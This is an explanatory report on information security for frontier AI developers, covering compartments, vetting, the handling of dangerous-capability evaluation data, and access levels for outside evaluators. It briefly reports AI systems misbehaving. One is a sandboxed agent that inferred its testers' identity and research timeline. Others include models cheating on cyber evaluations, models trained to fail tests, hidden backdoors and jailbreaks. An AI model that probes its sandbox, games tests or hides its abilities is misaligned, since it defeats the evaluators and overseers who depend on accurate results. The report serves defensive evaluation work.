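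AI models, like executives and system administrators, can have access to more than one compartment. Starting at ISL2, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for controls on using insights as training data, and at ISL4 they exclude AI coding assistants that run outside the organisation's own systems. A developer should give each compartment its own assistant, or count a shared assistant as a member of every compartment whose files it can read.

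Compartments also work only if the secret can be divided. A training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code divides fairly naturally, but anyone who needs to use a trick that fits in two sentences will probably know all of it. A short list of people allowed to know such a trick protects it better than compartments do.

### The evidence behind the levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues based the levels on a literature search, follow-up interviews and a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Twenty experts took part, ten in person and ten remotely at their own pace. They judged which attack routes were feasible for each class of attacker and how well defenders could counter them. The researchers compared the two sets of judgements to find where draft levels were too weak or too strong, then revised the levels after a further round of comments.

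This produced the list of 44 attack routes, in nine categories. The experts consistently ranked human intelligence highest, which ranges from bribing staff to coaxing information out of them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that technical controls alone can't stop the accidental leaks that also worried the experts. If that is right, a developer that spends its whole security budget on encryption is neglecting the most likely leak. Shorter access lists help because people can't accidentally reveal information they were never given.

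A developer can't use such judgements to work out whether 0.1% a year is ten times too high or too low. The experts agreed strongly that protecting insights requires sophisticated compartments, and they largely agreed on the first two levels. Most people from the intelligence community considered expensive physical measures, such as shielded facilities, essential against states, but some people from conventional cybersecurity doubted them. The experts also disagreed about measures that slow research. Both sides generally accepted that strong security was burdensome and that the threat was real, but they disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets were worth the trouble.

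How many people should know a secret depends on what the secret is. A method that makes large training runs cheaper mainly helps those who can afford such runs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that techniques applied after the main training, or while a model is running, may deserve particular attention because they are often cheap and simple to use. A small team could apply them to a publicly available model and make it considerably more capable. To prevent severe harm, a developer should therefore let the fewest people know about cheap methods that bring out dangerous abilities, even when other secrets are worth more to competitors.

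### The SL5 standard's vetting tiers

A developer can also try to reduce each person's chance of leaking by vetting them. *Security Architecture Overview*, which summarises a proposed standard for SL5, defines five sensitivity levels for staff, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on their access to protected models and critical infrastructure.

| | SenL-1 | Upper levels |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Baseline checks | Verified interviews with the person and their references, at SenL-4 and SenL-5 |
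| Monitoring | Periodic checks | Intensive monitoring of how the person uses compartmented systems |
| Obligations | A standard non-disclosure agreement | Special protocols for custodians and restrictions after they leave the job |

Staff may store or process protected information only in areas called "Red Zones". Only people at SenL-5 may enter these areas without an escort, and a two-person rule applies to them there. All hardware and access points for the protected network, which supports model development, training and internal deployment, must be in Red Zones. Anyone who uses a terminal on the network therefore seems to need either the highest level or a permanent escort. That might include most of the research staff at a frontier developer, so the five levels could distinguish between staff less than they appear to.

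A cap makes this kind of vetting much more practical. Suppose a full investigation takes an investigator 40 hours, and each investigator has 34 productive hours a week. Vetting 300 people within 13 weeks would take about 27 investigators, while vetting 50 would take five. The 13-week limit is realistic because the SL5 Task Force, in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, says it wants US developers to be able to activate SL5 within three to six months of choosing to do so. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that organisations have to invest in such vetting programmes well before they need them, so a developer that hopes to activate SL5 in three months should already have vetted the people it will rely on.

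*Security Architecture Overview* calls its scheme the "strongest feasible private-sector approximation" of government clearances, and concedes that companies may need government help to meet the threat. The concession is appropriate, because a private investigator can check a candidate's degree and interview former managers, but usually can't find out whether an intelligence service already has a file on them. Vetting also does little to guard against carelessness, since someone with honest references, no debts and no foreign contacts can still reveal too much in casual conversation.

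### OpenAI's tents

OpenAI reportedly used something like compartments while developing o1, one of its first reasoning models, in 2024. The public account comes from a July 2025 *Financial Times* article that relied on unnamed people close to the company. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) reports that the article described "tenting", which let only people admitted to a project see its information. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* adds that people working on o1, then codenamed Strawberry, could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access.

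SiliconANGLE reported that the practice made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development. One person told the *Financial Times* that "you either had everything or nothing". That sounds like a cap without internal compartments, where an engineer who needed one component of o1 could either learn about the whole project or get no help. An all-or-nothing rule can also weaken secrecy, because managers under pressure will admit people who need only a small part. The same person said that OpenAI was later giving more people access to only the things they needed, which is closer to ISL3.

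OpenAI had been strengthening its security since 2024 and sped up this work after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. OpenAI claimed that DeepSeek had improperly copied its models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek had not commented on the claim. Tents would do little against distillation, since the copier needs only the model's answers, not information from employees. Once OpenAI was selling a reasoning model, tents could protect only the details of the method, not the basic idea.

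These public accounts contain no evidence of how well the tents worked, and the later dispute over OpenAI's shared code repository doesn't settle the question. The case is better evidence of the drawbacks of compartments than of their effectiveness.

### A policy for dangerous knowledge

Lists and compartments work only if staff know what belongs in them. DoD's special access programmes use written security classification guides for this purpose. An AI developer needs a similar guide for information hazards, and it should cover unplanned discoveries.

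Suppose an engineer tuning a public model for an ordinary coding task finds that a small change makes it much better at designing attacks on power grids. Only the engineer knows at first, but if they ask for advice in a team channel, 40 people may know within the hour, and that can't be undone. The policy should therefore name one or two people whom any employee can tell about such a finding, and ask the employee to tell nobody else until one of them replies. They should reply within a working day, because an engineer who hears nothing for a week will ask a friend.

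The people who receive such reports need authority to restrict a finding immediately, for a fixed period such as two weeks, before they are sure it is dangerous. Meanwhile, they can ask a specialist whether the finding is new, how much skill it takes to use and whether it would help defenders. Consulting more people spreads the finding further, so they should ask the specialist most likely to settle the question instead of convening a large committee.

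A final decision to restrict information should state who may know it, who may give others access, and when someone will review the restriction. The review date matters because some information needs protection for longer than the rest. Once a rival has published a training technique, restricting it only slows the developer's own staff. A restriction on a workable attack may need to last until the vulnerable systems have changed.

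The policy also has to cover what people say outside the company. RAND's benchmarks add structured exit procedures at ISL2, formal sensitivity labels at ISL3 and reviews of publications at ISL4. A departing researcher should get a short written description of the subjects that are still restricted. It should be specific enough to follow but shouldn't contain the secrets themselves, since the researcher's next employer might see it. A vague agreement not to discuss "confidential technical matters" is worse, since even a conscientious person can't tell what it forbids.

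### Objections to keeping people out

The most immediate objection is that research suffers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that ISL5's ban on belonging to two top compartments is particularly difficult in AI, because researchers often need to combine insights from several areas. If each request across compartments takes 2.5 hours of staff time and there are 40 a week, the company loses 100 hours a week, or the work of about three people. The indirect losses may be much larger. Dr Chen might wait three days for an answer that she could have read in five minutes, or not ask at all. Two teams might spend a month on the same failed experiment.

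Safety work is especially exposed to this problem. Suppose one team gives a model better memory while another gives it more freedom to act, and the combination is more dangerous than either change. A safety researcher may need to see this, but no one will notice it unless someone is allowed to know about both changes. A developer should therefore reserve places for safety staff when it caps the number of people who can know about a project they have to assess, and accept that these people will be attractive targets. Even a very cautious company should not apply ISL5 to everything. RAND's framework allows different levels for different assets, and most research can probably stay at ISL2 while a few methods get much tighter protection.

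Short lists also reduce the number of potential whistleblowers, and the same formula gives the chance that at least one of them will report a problem. Suppose a developer is hiding a serious danger, and each employee who knows about it has a 1% chance of reporting it outside the company. If 1,000 people know, a report is almost certain. If 50 know, the chance is 39%, and if ten know, it is under 10%. A company could hide its own misconduct using secrecy rules it adopted against spies, and the people enforcing them might sincerely believe they were stopping leaks.

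A whistleblower rarely needs the most dangerous information. An employee doesn't need to know the training method or read any of the model's answers to report that a run continued after the model crossed its danger threshold. A developer can therefore limit technical details to a few people while telling many more which restricted runs exist, what rules apply to them and whether the company has granted exceptions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower reporting and protection at ISL2, before formal compartments begin, which is the right order. Each compartment's non-disclosure agreement should state that it doesn't prevent staff from reporting suspected wrongdoing to the authorities, and should name someone outside the project who may hear the details.

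The objection about power is harder to answer. If ten people control the strongest model in the world and nobody else understands what it can do, they could use it for their own ends or train it to favour them. Multi-party approval offers little protection when all the approvers belong to that group. Compartments might even help them, because the engineers who could otherwise recognise the plan would each see only a harmless piece of it.

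Government secrecy offers a partial model. DoD's special access programmes are closed to nearly everyone, but the DoD manual provides for inspections, some unannounced, and for access by Congress. Some of the congressional offices that oversee these programmes are approved to hold information about them, and a DoD office checks that they follow the security rules. No legislature oversees a private company in this way, and its board may know only what the chief executive chooses to report.

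At a minimum, the people in the smallest circle shouldn't choose its members or set its size. The board could keep a complete list of compartments, with their purposes and headcounts. For each of the most sensitive compartments, it could also appoint at least one member who reports directly to the board. That person would count toward the cap and, if each member has a 0.1% chance of leaking per year, would raise a ten-person compartment's yearly chance of a leak from about 1% to 1.1%. That increase seems worth accepting to have a member whom management can't dismiss.

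## Handling test questions, model answers and results

Caps and compartments limit who learns a dangerous fact. People who run dangerous-capability evaluations deliberately collect such facts, write them down and have experts check them. Their files can therefore help even an attacker who hasn't stolen the model.

### What each item reveals

Evaluation material varies a lot in how much it would help someone plan an attack. The table lists the most revealing items first.

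| Material | What an attacker could learn | What the developer can do after a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Correct model answers and the answer key | How to carry out a step | Nothing that makes readers forget it |
| The full question set | Which steps experts consider important or difficult | Write a new test, though the old questions stay informative |
| Results for each step, with the model named | Which model to use, and for which part of an attack | Fix or withdraw the model, unless its weights are already public |
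| Methods for drawing out abilities | How to get more help from a model they already have | Strengthen the safeguards on models it still controls |
| An overall score | Whether a model is worth stealing or tricking | The same |
| One redacted question | Roughly how hard the test is | Usually nothing is necessary |

Question sets reveal more as they become more complete. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biology benchmark for models that act as agents, recommends matching tasks to the steps of a pathway to harm, so that evaluators can estimate whether a model could complete the whole pathway. This helps measurement, but a well-designed set then starts to look like an outline of the attack. The paper's design principles also include minimising information hazards, and the two aims conflict.

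Evaluators also have a reason to keep harmless questions private. If the questions leak into training data, a model may score well because it has seen them before, which Chan and colleagues warn can inflate its apparent capability. A developer that knows the questions could also train a model to fail them, which would make it look safer than it is. Evaluators should record why each question is private, because those withheld only to protect the test can be released once it is retired, while those that describe a dangerous procedure need to stay secret.

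### Writing and sharing the questions

The easiest control is to avoid writing the most hazardous questions. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) divides its chemical and biological tests into public evaluations, private ones on dual-use abilities, and private ones on work that maps directly to harmful agents or to deliberate stand-ins for them. A stand-in lets evaluators test similar skills without writing down a procedure for the real agent. However, results on a stand-in are weaker evidence about the real agent, because a model may succeed with one and fail with the other.

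If a stand-in isn't suitable, the developer can split the writing. Suppose a test covers six stages of laboratory work, with three people writing and checking each stage and two custodians holding the full set. Only the custodians could then leak the whole test, whereas all 20 people could if they worked in one shared document. If each person had a 0.1% chance of leaking per year (an invented figure), splitting the work would reduce the yearly chance that someone leaks the full set from about 2% to 0.2%.

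Researchers share benchmarks in several ways. The public version of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a widely used set of questions on hazardous knowledge, was strictly filtered to remove the most sensitive information, according to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) publishes two paired example evaluations and restricts access to the full set of 107. The public examples are probably enough for a reader to see what kind of test it is.

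A custodian who restricts access still needs a rule for who qualifies. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), proposes matching a tool's risk level to criteria for legitimate users and ways of verifying them. The framework covers software, but a custodian could screen requests for a question set in a similar way.

Test questions can also leak to the model's developer, because they are normally sent to that developer's servers. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a way to prevent this. Two evaluators, AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside secure enclaves, which are hardware-protected areas of a computer whose contents even its administrators can't read. Google DeepMind didn't see the prompts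 or responses, and the evaluators didn't see the weights. An earlier pilot by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK institute had used only public material, including GPT-2, a small, old model.

The arrangement protects the test, but the evaluators still have to guard any dangerous answers. It also stops the developer from noticing an evaluator who asks something outside the agreed test, so someone on the evaluator's side has to check for that.

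### Grading with fewer readers

Multiple-choice tests are the safest to grade because a script can do it, so nobody has to read a procedure. But *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting evaluations (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), notes that multiple-choice scores may correlate poorly with performance on open-ended questions, which are closer to what an attacker would ask.

A second model can grade written answers, with experts checking only a sample. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of good reporting in which three experts check a random 10% of responses (192 of 1,920). The grading model must run inside the restricted environment because it receives the question, the answer and often a reference solution. It also needs validation, since McCaslin and colleagues report that automated graders can favour answers from their own model family.

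If people must do the grading, the developer can give each grader only part of an answer. Suppose an answer has eight steps and there are four graders. If one person grades each step, each grader reads two steps. But reliable grading requires more than one opinion, and if three people grade each step, each grader reads six. Limiting each grader to two steps would then take 12 graders, so more people would see something hazardous, but each would see only a quarter of the answer.

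Each grader should keep the same steps throughout. If the system picked two steps at random for each answer, a grader who marked ten similar answers to one question would see more than seven of the eight steps on average. With fixed steps, however, nobody notices when step three contradicts step six, so one senior grader could read a small number of whole answers to check for contradictions.

Graders also don't need to know which model wrote an answer. STREAM covers whether grading was blind, because blinding reduces bias. It also prevents a careless grader from revealing which model is good at virology.

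### Storing and deleting transcripts

A transcript contains the prompt, the model's answer and, for an agent, the commands it ran. It is usually small, so an egress limit won't protect it. Graders should read transcripts on a controlled system that doesn't allow downloads, and analysts who only need statistics shouldn't open them.

Health researchers already work this way in trusted research environments. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes how approved users bring their code to the protected data, and only outputs that pass a risk check can leave. An evaluation analyst could use the same arrangement to compare scores across question types without seeing any answers.

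Transcripts should also stay out of training data, company-wide search and any system in which the next model will be tested. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that, despite its countermeasures, an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name, inferred a human operator's identity and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Leaving an old answer key within reach of such an agent would expose the answers and invalidate the test.

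Deleting transcripts early leaves fewer files that can leak but destroys evidence. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations in July 2026, and a score alone may not show whether a model solved a task or exploited a flaw in the test. A reasonable rule is to keep complete transcripts until a fixed period, such as 90 days, has passed after the release decision and any outside review. The developer would then delete the hazardous text, including copies in backups and graders' accounts.

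Records stripped of operational details can still support the statistics. *BioDisclose* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical requests, gives each test item a code for its domain, scenario, style of request and variant. Its record-keeping scheme retains these codes, the labels for each response and other harmless details, so other researchers can reproduce the totals. They can't check whether a grader was right, though. To allow that check, the developer could keep a small sealed sample that two custodians must open together, or rerun the questions on a saved copy of the model, though the answers will differ somewhat.

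### Biosecurity data levels

Bloomfield and colleagues propose a five-level scale for newly created pathogen data that could be used to train biological models. The scale does not classify test questions, but it is the most detailed proposal here for linking biological information to particular access controls.

| Level | Kind of data | Access control | Technical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nearly all biological data | None; monitoring is optional | None |
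| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Managed access | Audit logs, detection of unusual use, download limits, risk scoring, a record of the user's purpose |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Accredited identity | The above, plus hardware keys and watermarks |
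| BDL-3 | Transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion and drug resistance in viruses likely to infect humans | Approval of the use | The above inside a trusted research environment, plus decoy records and checks on how users type |
| BDL-4 | Variants with enhanced dangerous properties, from families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening in advance | The above, plus provenance records and facial recognition |

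The BDL names resemble those of biosafety levels, but BDL-3 data need not come from a BSL-3 laboratory. Evaluators could apply the scale to tests that include such data, giving each test at least the level of its most sensitive item.

Evo 2's developers filtered its training data, but other researchers partly undid the effect by fine-tuning the model. In October 2026, AISI likewise found that filtering was effective for protein models but not necessarily durable. Undoing the filtering requires the removed data, so restricting access to those data could make it harder.

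Bloomfield and colleagues describe their levels as hypotheses. They assume that experimental data on what a virus does are more dangerous than its genetic sequence, but acknowledge that several models predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If such predictions become good enough, some BDL-1 data should be at a higher level. They would also lift restrictions on pathogens causing a significant outbreak, and give researchers a guaranteed deadline for decisions and an independent appeal. A company that classifies test material should copy the deadline and the appeal, because its researchers will otherwise wait weeks for a decision on a harmless dataset.

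### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, suggests three tiers for who should read what from a biological evaluation. It draws on discussions with experts and the Forum's members.

| Tier | Readers | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, general field, outline of methods, participants' expertise, main findings, limitations, and usually the models tested and example tasks |
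| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods and analysis, and an account of how evaluators enhanced the model |
| 3 | Those responsible for guarding against the risk, such as the developer and sometimes an agency | Specific vulnerabilities, the training data used to improve a model at a biological test, and private datasets |

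Some items move between tiers depending on the result. The Forum would normally name the models tested, for example, but not if the results would reveal an exploitable weakness that significantly increases biological risk. Details of a vulnerability can circulate more widely after the developer fixes it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

This flexibility can create an attention hazard, since a single vague sentence after eight detailed reports would point readers to the dangerous model. A developer can reduce this hazard by choosing the format of its public report before the results arrive and using the same format for every model.

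According to the Forum's footnotes, many experts wanted to publish enhancement methods, such as fine-tuning or extra software tools, but there wasn't enough agreement to put them in Tier 1. The suggested compromise is to publish the amount of effort, such as hours spent, and general principles, such as whether the model had tools. Some experts also want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check the claim, and the results are less hazardous. More openness seems right for the results but not for the test questions, which the developer will want to reuse on a stronger model.

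### The STREAM standard

STREAM gives developers a more exact checklist, with 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues developed it in consultation with 23 experts. The criteria cover the threat, the test's construction and grading, the methods used to draw out the model's abilities, the model's performance, comparison with people, and interpretation of the results. A report gets one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies.

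The standard is meant to avoid making developers publish dangerous details. They can black out the pathogen and procedure in an example question, provided that readers can still see how complex the task is. For other sensitive information, the developer can show the details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and print that body's statement in the report. This works only if the body gets enough time and can publish its doubts. A statement that it has seen the material is much weaker than a statement that the material supports the developer's conclusion.

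STREAM grades how well an evaluation is reported, not the quality of the evaluation itself. A developer could get full marks for clearly describing a bad evaluation, although readers would then be able to see that it was bad.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three reports that predated it, published in spring 2025 for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report partly satisfied 16 of the 23 criteria they counted, but none gave an example question or stated concretely what would prove its conclusions wrong. The Opus 4 report described a private set of 33 questions on bioweapons so briefly that readers couldn't tell whether it tested recall of facts or planning. These reports were among the most detailed of their time, and *Evaluation Cards*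 (2026), which examined results for 5,816 models, found that reporting across the field remains inconsistent.

### Classified nuclear evaluations

Some test questions depend on information that a company isn't allowed to hold. AISI gives this as one reason for governments to run evaluations themselves, since their evaluators can use national-security information.

In the best-documented case, Anthropic and the US Department of Energy's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) brought the model into a top secret environment instead of taking secrets out. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that NNSA experts had been trying since April 2024 to get dangerous nuclear information from Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first time a frontier model had been used in such an environment.

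After a year of such testing, Anthropic and NNSA began developing safeguards together. NNSA supplied a list of nuclear risk indicators, and the two developed a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into benign and concerning. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, the validation used more than 300 synthetic prompts, and NNSA confirmed whether the classifier had judged them correctly. Anthropic could therefore receive indicators and verdicts without needing the secrets behind them. The classifier reached 96% accuracy in testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), and Anthropic began using it on Claude conversations.

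This is a good pattern for other subjects where the government knows more than the developer. But engineers may have to fix a failure they aren't cleared to read about, and they might never find out if an indicator is missing from the list. An outsider who reads the 96% figure also can't tell how hard the prompts were.

Classified testing now extends to more companies. In May 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that support this testing (Fox Business, *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*). Specialists from several agencies can take part. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, classified or not (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

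Other countries gain little reassurance from results they can't read. CEPA, a think tank, writes that governments don't want to depend on companies' claims or classified US assessments. It contrasts these with AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos, which AISI published within a week of getting access. According to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI used to share its results mainly within government and with AI companies. It published that wider summary in December 2025, after two years of testing, and the UK government said it wanted to build trust and improve public understanding.

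### How much to publish

Openness lets other people catch mistakes. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test. The company had used a version in which the model picks one correct option. Reed and colleagues point out that when the test's designers required every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version had hidden real progress in a dangerous subject. OpenAI disclosed which version it used, and this told attackers nothing useful.

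McCaslin and colleagues also cite examples from other industries. Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests, and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Neither case shows that AI companies do the same, but a company that designs, runs and scores its own evaluations shouldn't expect people to accept its results without supporting evidence.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers publish results from before and after they add safeguards. If the model scores poorly even without safeguards, a theft of the weights would add little biological risk. If only its refusals keep the score low, the developer might still offer the model through a monitored interface but shouldn't publish the weights. If the model is capable and doesn't refuse to help, Bowen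 and colleagues would not release it in any form without stronger safeguards. They found that companies rarely tested both versions.

The main argument for withholding results is that thieves and jailbreakers can learn what they would gain from a model if it scores highly when tested without safeguards. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. The concern is greatest for models whose weights are already public, because nobody can withdraw them. In 2024, AISI published findings on four leading models without naming them. By 2026 it was naming open-weight models such as Kimi K3 in its cyber assessments, which helps defenders prepare but also helps attackers choose a model.

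The case for publishing an overall score seems stronger. Serious attackers already assume that the newest models are the most capable, and they can try the public version themselves. Governments, customers and rival developers have fewer ways to find out what the models can do, but must decide how to respond. The case for publishing a score on a particular step seems weaker, because it could save an attacker weeks of trial and error but adds little to the public's understanding of the overall risk. If even an overall result is too sensitive to publish, Bowen and colleagues would require the developer to give it to approved government bodies.

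### One result in three versions

This example uses the 300 virology questions from the earlier access request, divided into six stages of 50 that the team labels A to F. The developer decided in advance that a score of 60% would trigger stronger safeguards. The results below are invented and contain no biological detail. The questions and answers stay in the restricted store and are not included even in the internal summary.

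**Internal team**

> The reduced-refusal version of the 12 June checkpoint answered 186 of 300 questions correctly (62%; 95% interval 57–67%). Twelve virologists averaged 55%. The model did best on stage D (41 of 50) and worst on stage B (19 of 50). The version planned for release answered 9 of 300. Two graders disagreed on 14 answers in stage D, and a third will review them by Friday.

**Government institute**

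> The reduced-refusal version scored 62%, compared with 55% for virologists and 3% for the version planned for release. Performance varied across stages. The sealed annex names the strongest stage, explains the threat model and describes the 80 hours spent drawing out the model's abilities. Your cleared staff can read the questions and a sample of answers at our office. We would like to know whether the evidence supports our decision to add safeguards.

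**Public**

> We tested the model on 300 private, short-answer questions about virology. It scored 62% (95% interval 57–67%) with refusals reduced, compared with 55% for twelve virologists. The version we are releasing answered 3% of the questions. We had set 60% as the score that triggers stronger safeguards, and those safeguards are now in place. The test measures written knowledge, not laboratory skill. A government institute has read the questions and the results we withheld, and its statement follows, including its disagreements with us.

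The public version should also include one redacted question. It omits the stage results because they could show an attacker the stage where the model helps most. The institute receives those results because it can't judge the threat without knowing which stage the model is strong at. If the institute found a jailbreak that made the released model answer like the reduced-refusal one, it would share the method only with the people able to fix the flaw, and the developer would have to remove the sentence about safeguards until the flaw was fixed.

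One person should prepare all three versions from the same record, and a second should compare them before they are released. Otherwise, a late correction to the internal score may never reach the public report. The second person should also compare the public version with last year's, because a stage that appears in only one of them would reveal what the developer meant to hide.

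## Giving outside evaluators access

An outsider who only reads a developer's results can check the developer's reasoning, but can't find out whether a better test would have revealed more. The outsider needs access to the model to test that. Evaluators with shallow access can miss a dangerous ability, but deeper access makes it easier to steal the model or tamper with it.

Some information helps evaluators but also exposes details of the model. Log-probabilities, for example, are numbers that show how likely a model is to produce each possible next piece of text. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. Evaluators who can only send it questions need about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing that answer. If they know which answer to look for, they can use log-probabilities to calculate its likelihood almost immediately. But Charnock, Tlaie and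 colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that people can also use these numbers to work out details of the model's size and architecture.

### Three access levels

Charnock and colleagues separate three aspects of access: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. They combine these into three levels, each including everything in the level below. In the table, "activations" are the numbers the network computes internally as it runs.

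| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Question the model, its checkpoints and a helpful-only version; read its raw reasoning; switch safety filters off | Fine-tune the model on the evaluators' own data; see log-probabilities and the filters' responses | See and change activations; fine-tune towards a goal the evaluators define; inspect the filters directly |
| Information | System prompt, tools, topics in the training data, brief statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | Detailed methods of internal tests; settings for running the model | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, rules for staff access |
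| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| When it may fit | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk | A significant jump in capability | A step change in capability, a release decision that depends on the result, or tools that can protect the model during inspection |

The levels rank how deeply evaluators can inspect a model, not how much harm they could do with it. Even AL1 includes a helpful-only version, and Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could ask it for help with a cyberattack. Developers should therefore vet evaluators even at AL1.

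More of one kind of access only partly makes up for a lack of another. A backdoor, hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off, is very hard to find by asking questions, even for evaluators who have the full training data. Documents are also of little use to evaluators without time to read them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had a total of six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

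Time is also the easiest aspect to compare with a standard. Under the EU code of practice, 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, but the non-profit evaluator Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is clearly within reach for frontier developers. They argue partly that companies often seek outside assessments voluntarily, so the benefits of wider access might outweigh the risks. This is weak evidence, because companies have mostly volunteered for shallow access. Their better argument is that evaluators can use many of the deeper methods through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. AL3 is less proven. When they wrote, no outside evaluator appeared to have tried white-box access, meaning full access to a model's internal workings, on a closed model. They acknowledge that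 they relied on public information about current practice and that the EU code, to which they match their levels, is open to interpretation.

### The RUSI risk matrix

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, convened a taskforce to work out what each kind of access puts at risk. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on three online workshops and individual consultations with a total of 39 experts, including staff of frontier developers, evaluators and cybersecurity specialists.

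The taskforce defined seven categories of security risk and treated weaponisation, the use of a model to cause real harm, as a possible outcome. Its summary lists six types of access, but the main text has seven, and the matrix has eight rows because it separates training data from evaluation data. The table below shows three of those rows as columns and adds some of the controls the taskforce suggested for each risk. A dash means the matrix gives no rating.

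| Risk | Asking questions | Reading internals | Changing internals | Suggested controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium | Secure enclaves, no exports, session logs, screening of staff |
| Reconstructing the developer's methods | Low | Medium | – | Need-to-know approval, interfaces limited to the task |
| Model manipulation | – | – | High | None listed |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | High | Medium | High | Isolated fine-tuning, time limits, disclosure agreements |
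| Weaponisation | Medium | Medium | High | Vetting, a deadline for reporting dangerous abilities |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium | Secure handling environments, training, incident notification |
| Stolen credentials | Medium | Medium | Medium | Hardware keys, a security check of the evaluator |
| Access that outlasts its purpose | Medium | – | High | Automatic expiry, checks for dormant accounts |

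The ratings describe how much a kind of access contributes to an attack, not how likely the attack is. A "high" rating means the attack would be significantly harder without that access. For example, asking questions gets a high rating for jailbreaks, although Hurel and colleagues consider it one of the least risky types of access overall.

The paper considers changing a model's internals the riskiest kind of access, yet its table of controls has no entry for such manipulation. A developer can fill this gap by giving evaluators a separate copy of the model to modify. The copy should run on servers that can't send anything to the training cluster or the public service, and the developer should delete it once nobody needs it to check the results.

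Hurel and colleagues call their ratings "indicative rather than conclusive" and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Their real-world examples don't necessarily come from outside evaluations, and they left out open models and government regulators. Google, which supported the project, is one of the companies that would have to grant the access the paper discusses, although the paper states that its views are not necessarily Google's. Evaluators as well as developers contributed to the ratings. The matrix is probably most useful as a list of questions to ask before granting access.

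RUSI's paper also borrows the labels AL1 to AL3 but applies them differently. Charnock and colleagues include a model's raw reasoning in AL1, while Hurel and colleagues include it in AL2. An agreement should therefore list the actual permissions, because promising only "AL1 access" could leave the two sides with different expectations.

### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers the weights of a model called LLaMA. The full model then appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, where anyone could download it. Hurel and colleagues class the leak as accidental exposure and attribute it to human and technical errors made worse by inadequate protection.

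Meta controlled who could receive LLaMA but not what they could do with their copies. If 500 people held copies, and each copy had the 0.1% yearly chance of leaking assumed earlier, the chance of at least one leak would be 39% a year. Closing the programme wouldn't help much, because the copies would still be on the researchers' machines.

If the researchers had used LLaMA on Meta's servers, Meta could have closed the account of anyone who misused it. The researchers would have had less freedom to experiment, but Meta could have given more people access at less risk because it could have revoked that access later.

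### Setting up an outside evaluation

The developer and the evaluator should first write down a question that a test could answer. For example, "Does the 12 June checkpoint hide its cyber abilities when it can tell that someone is testing it?" is specific enough to show what access the evaluator needs, while "Is the model safe?" is too broad.

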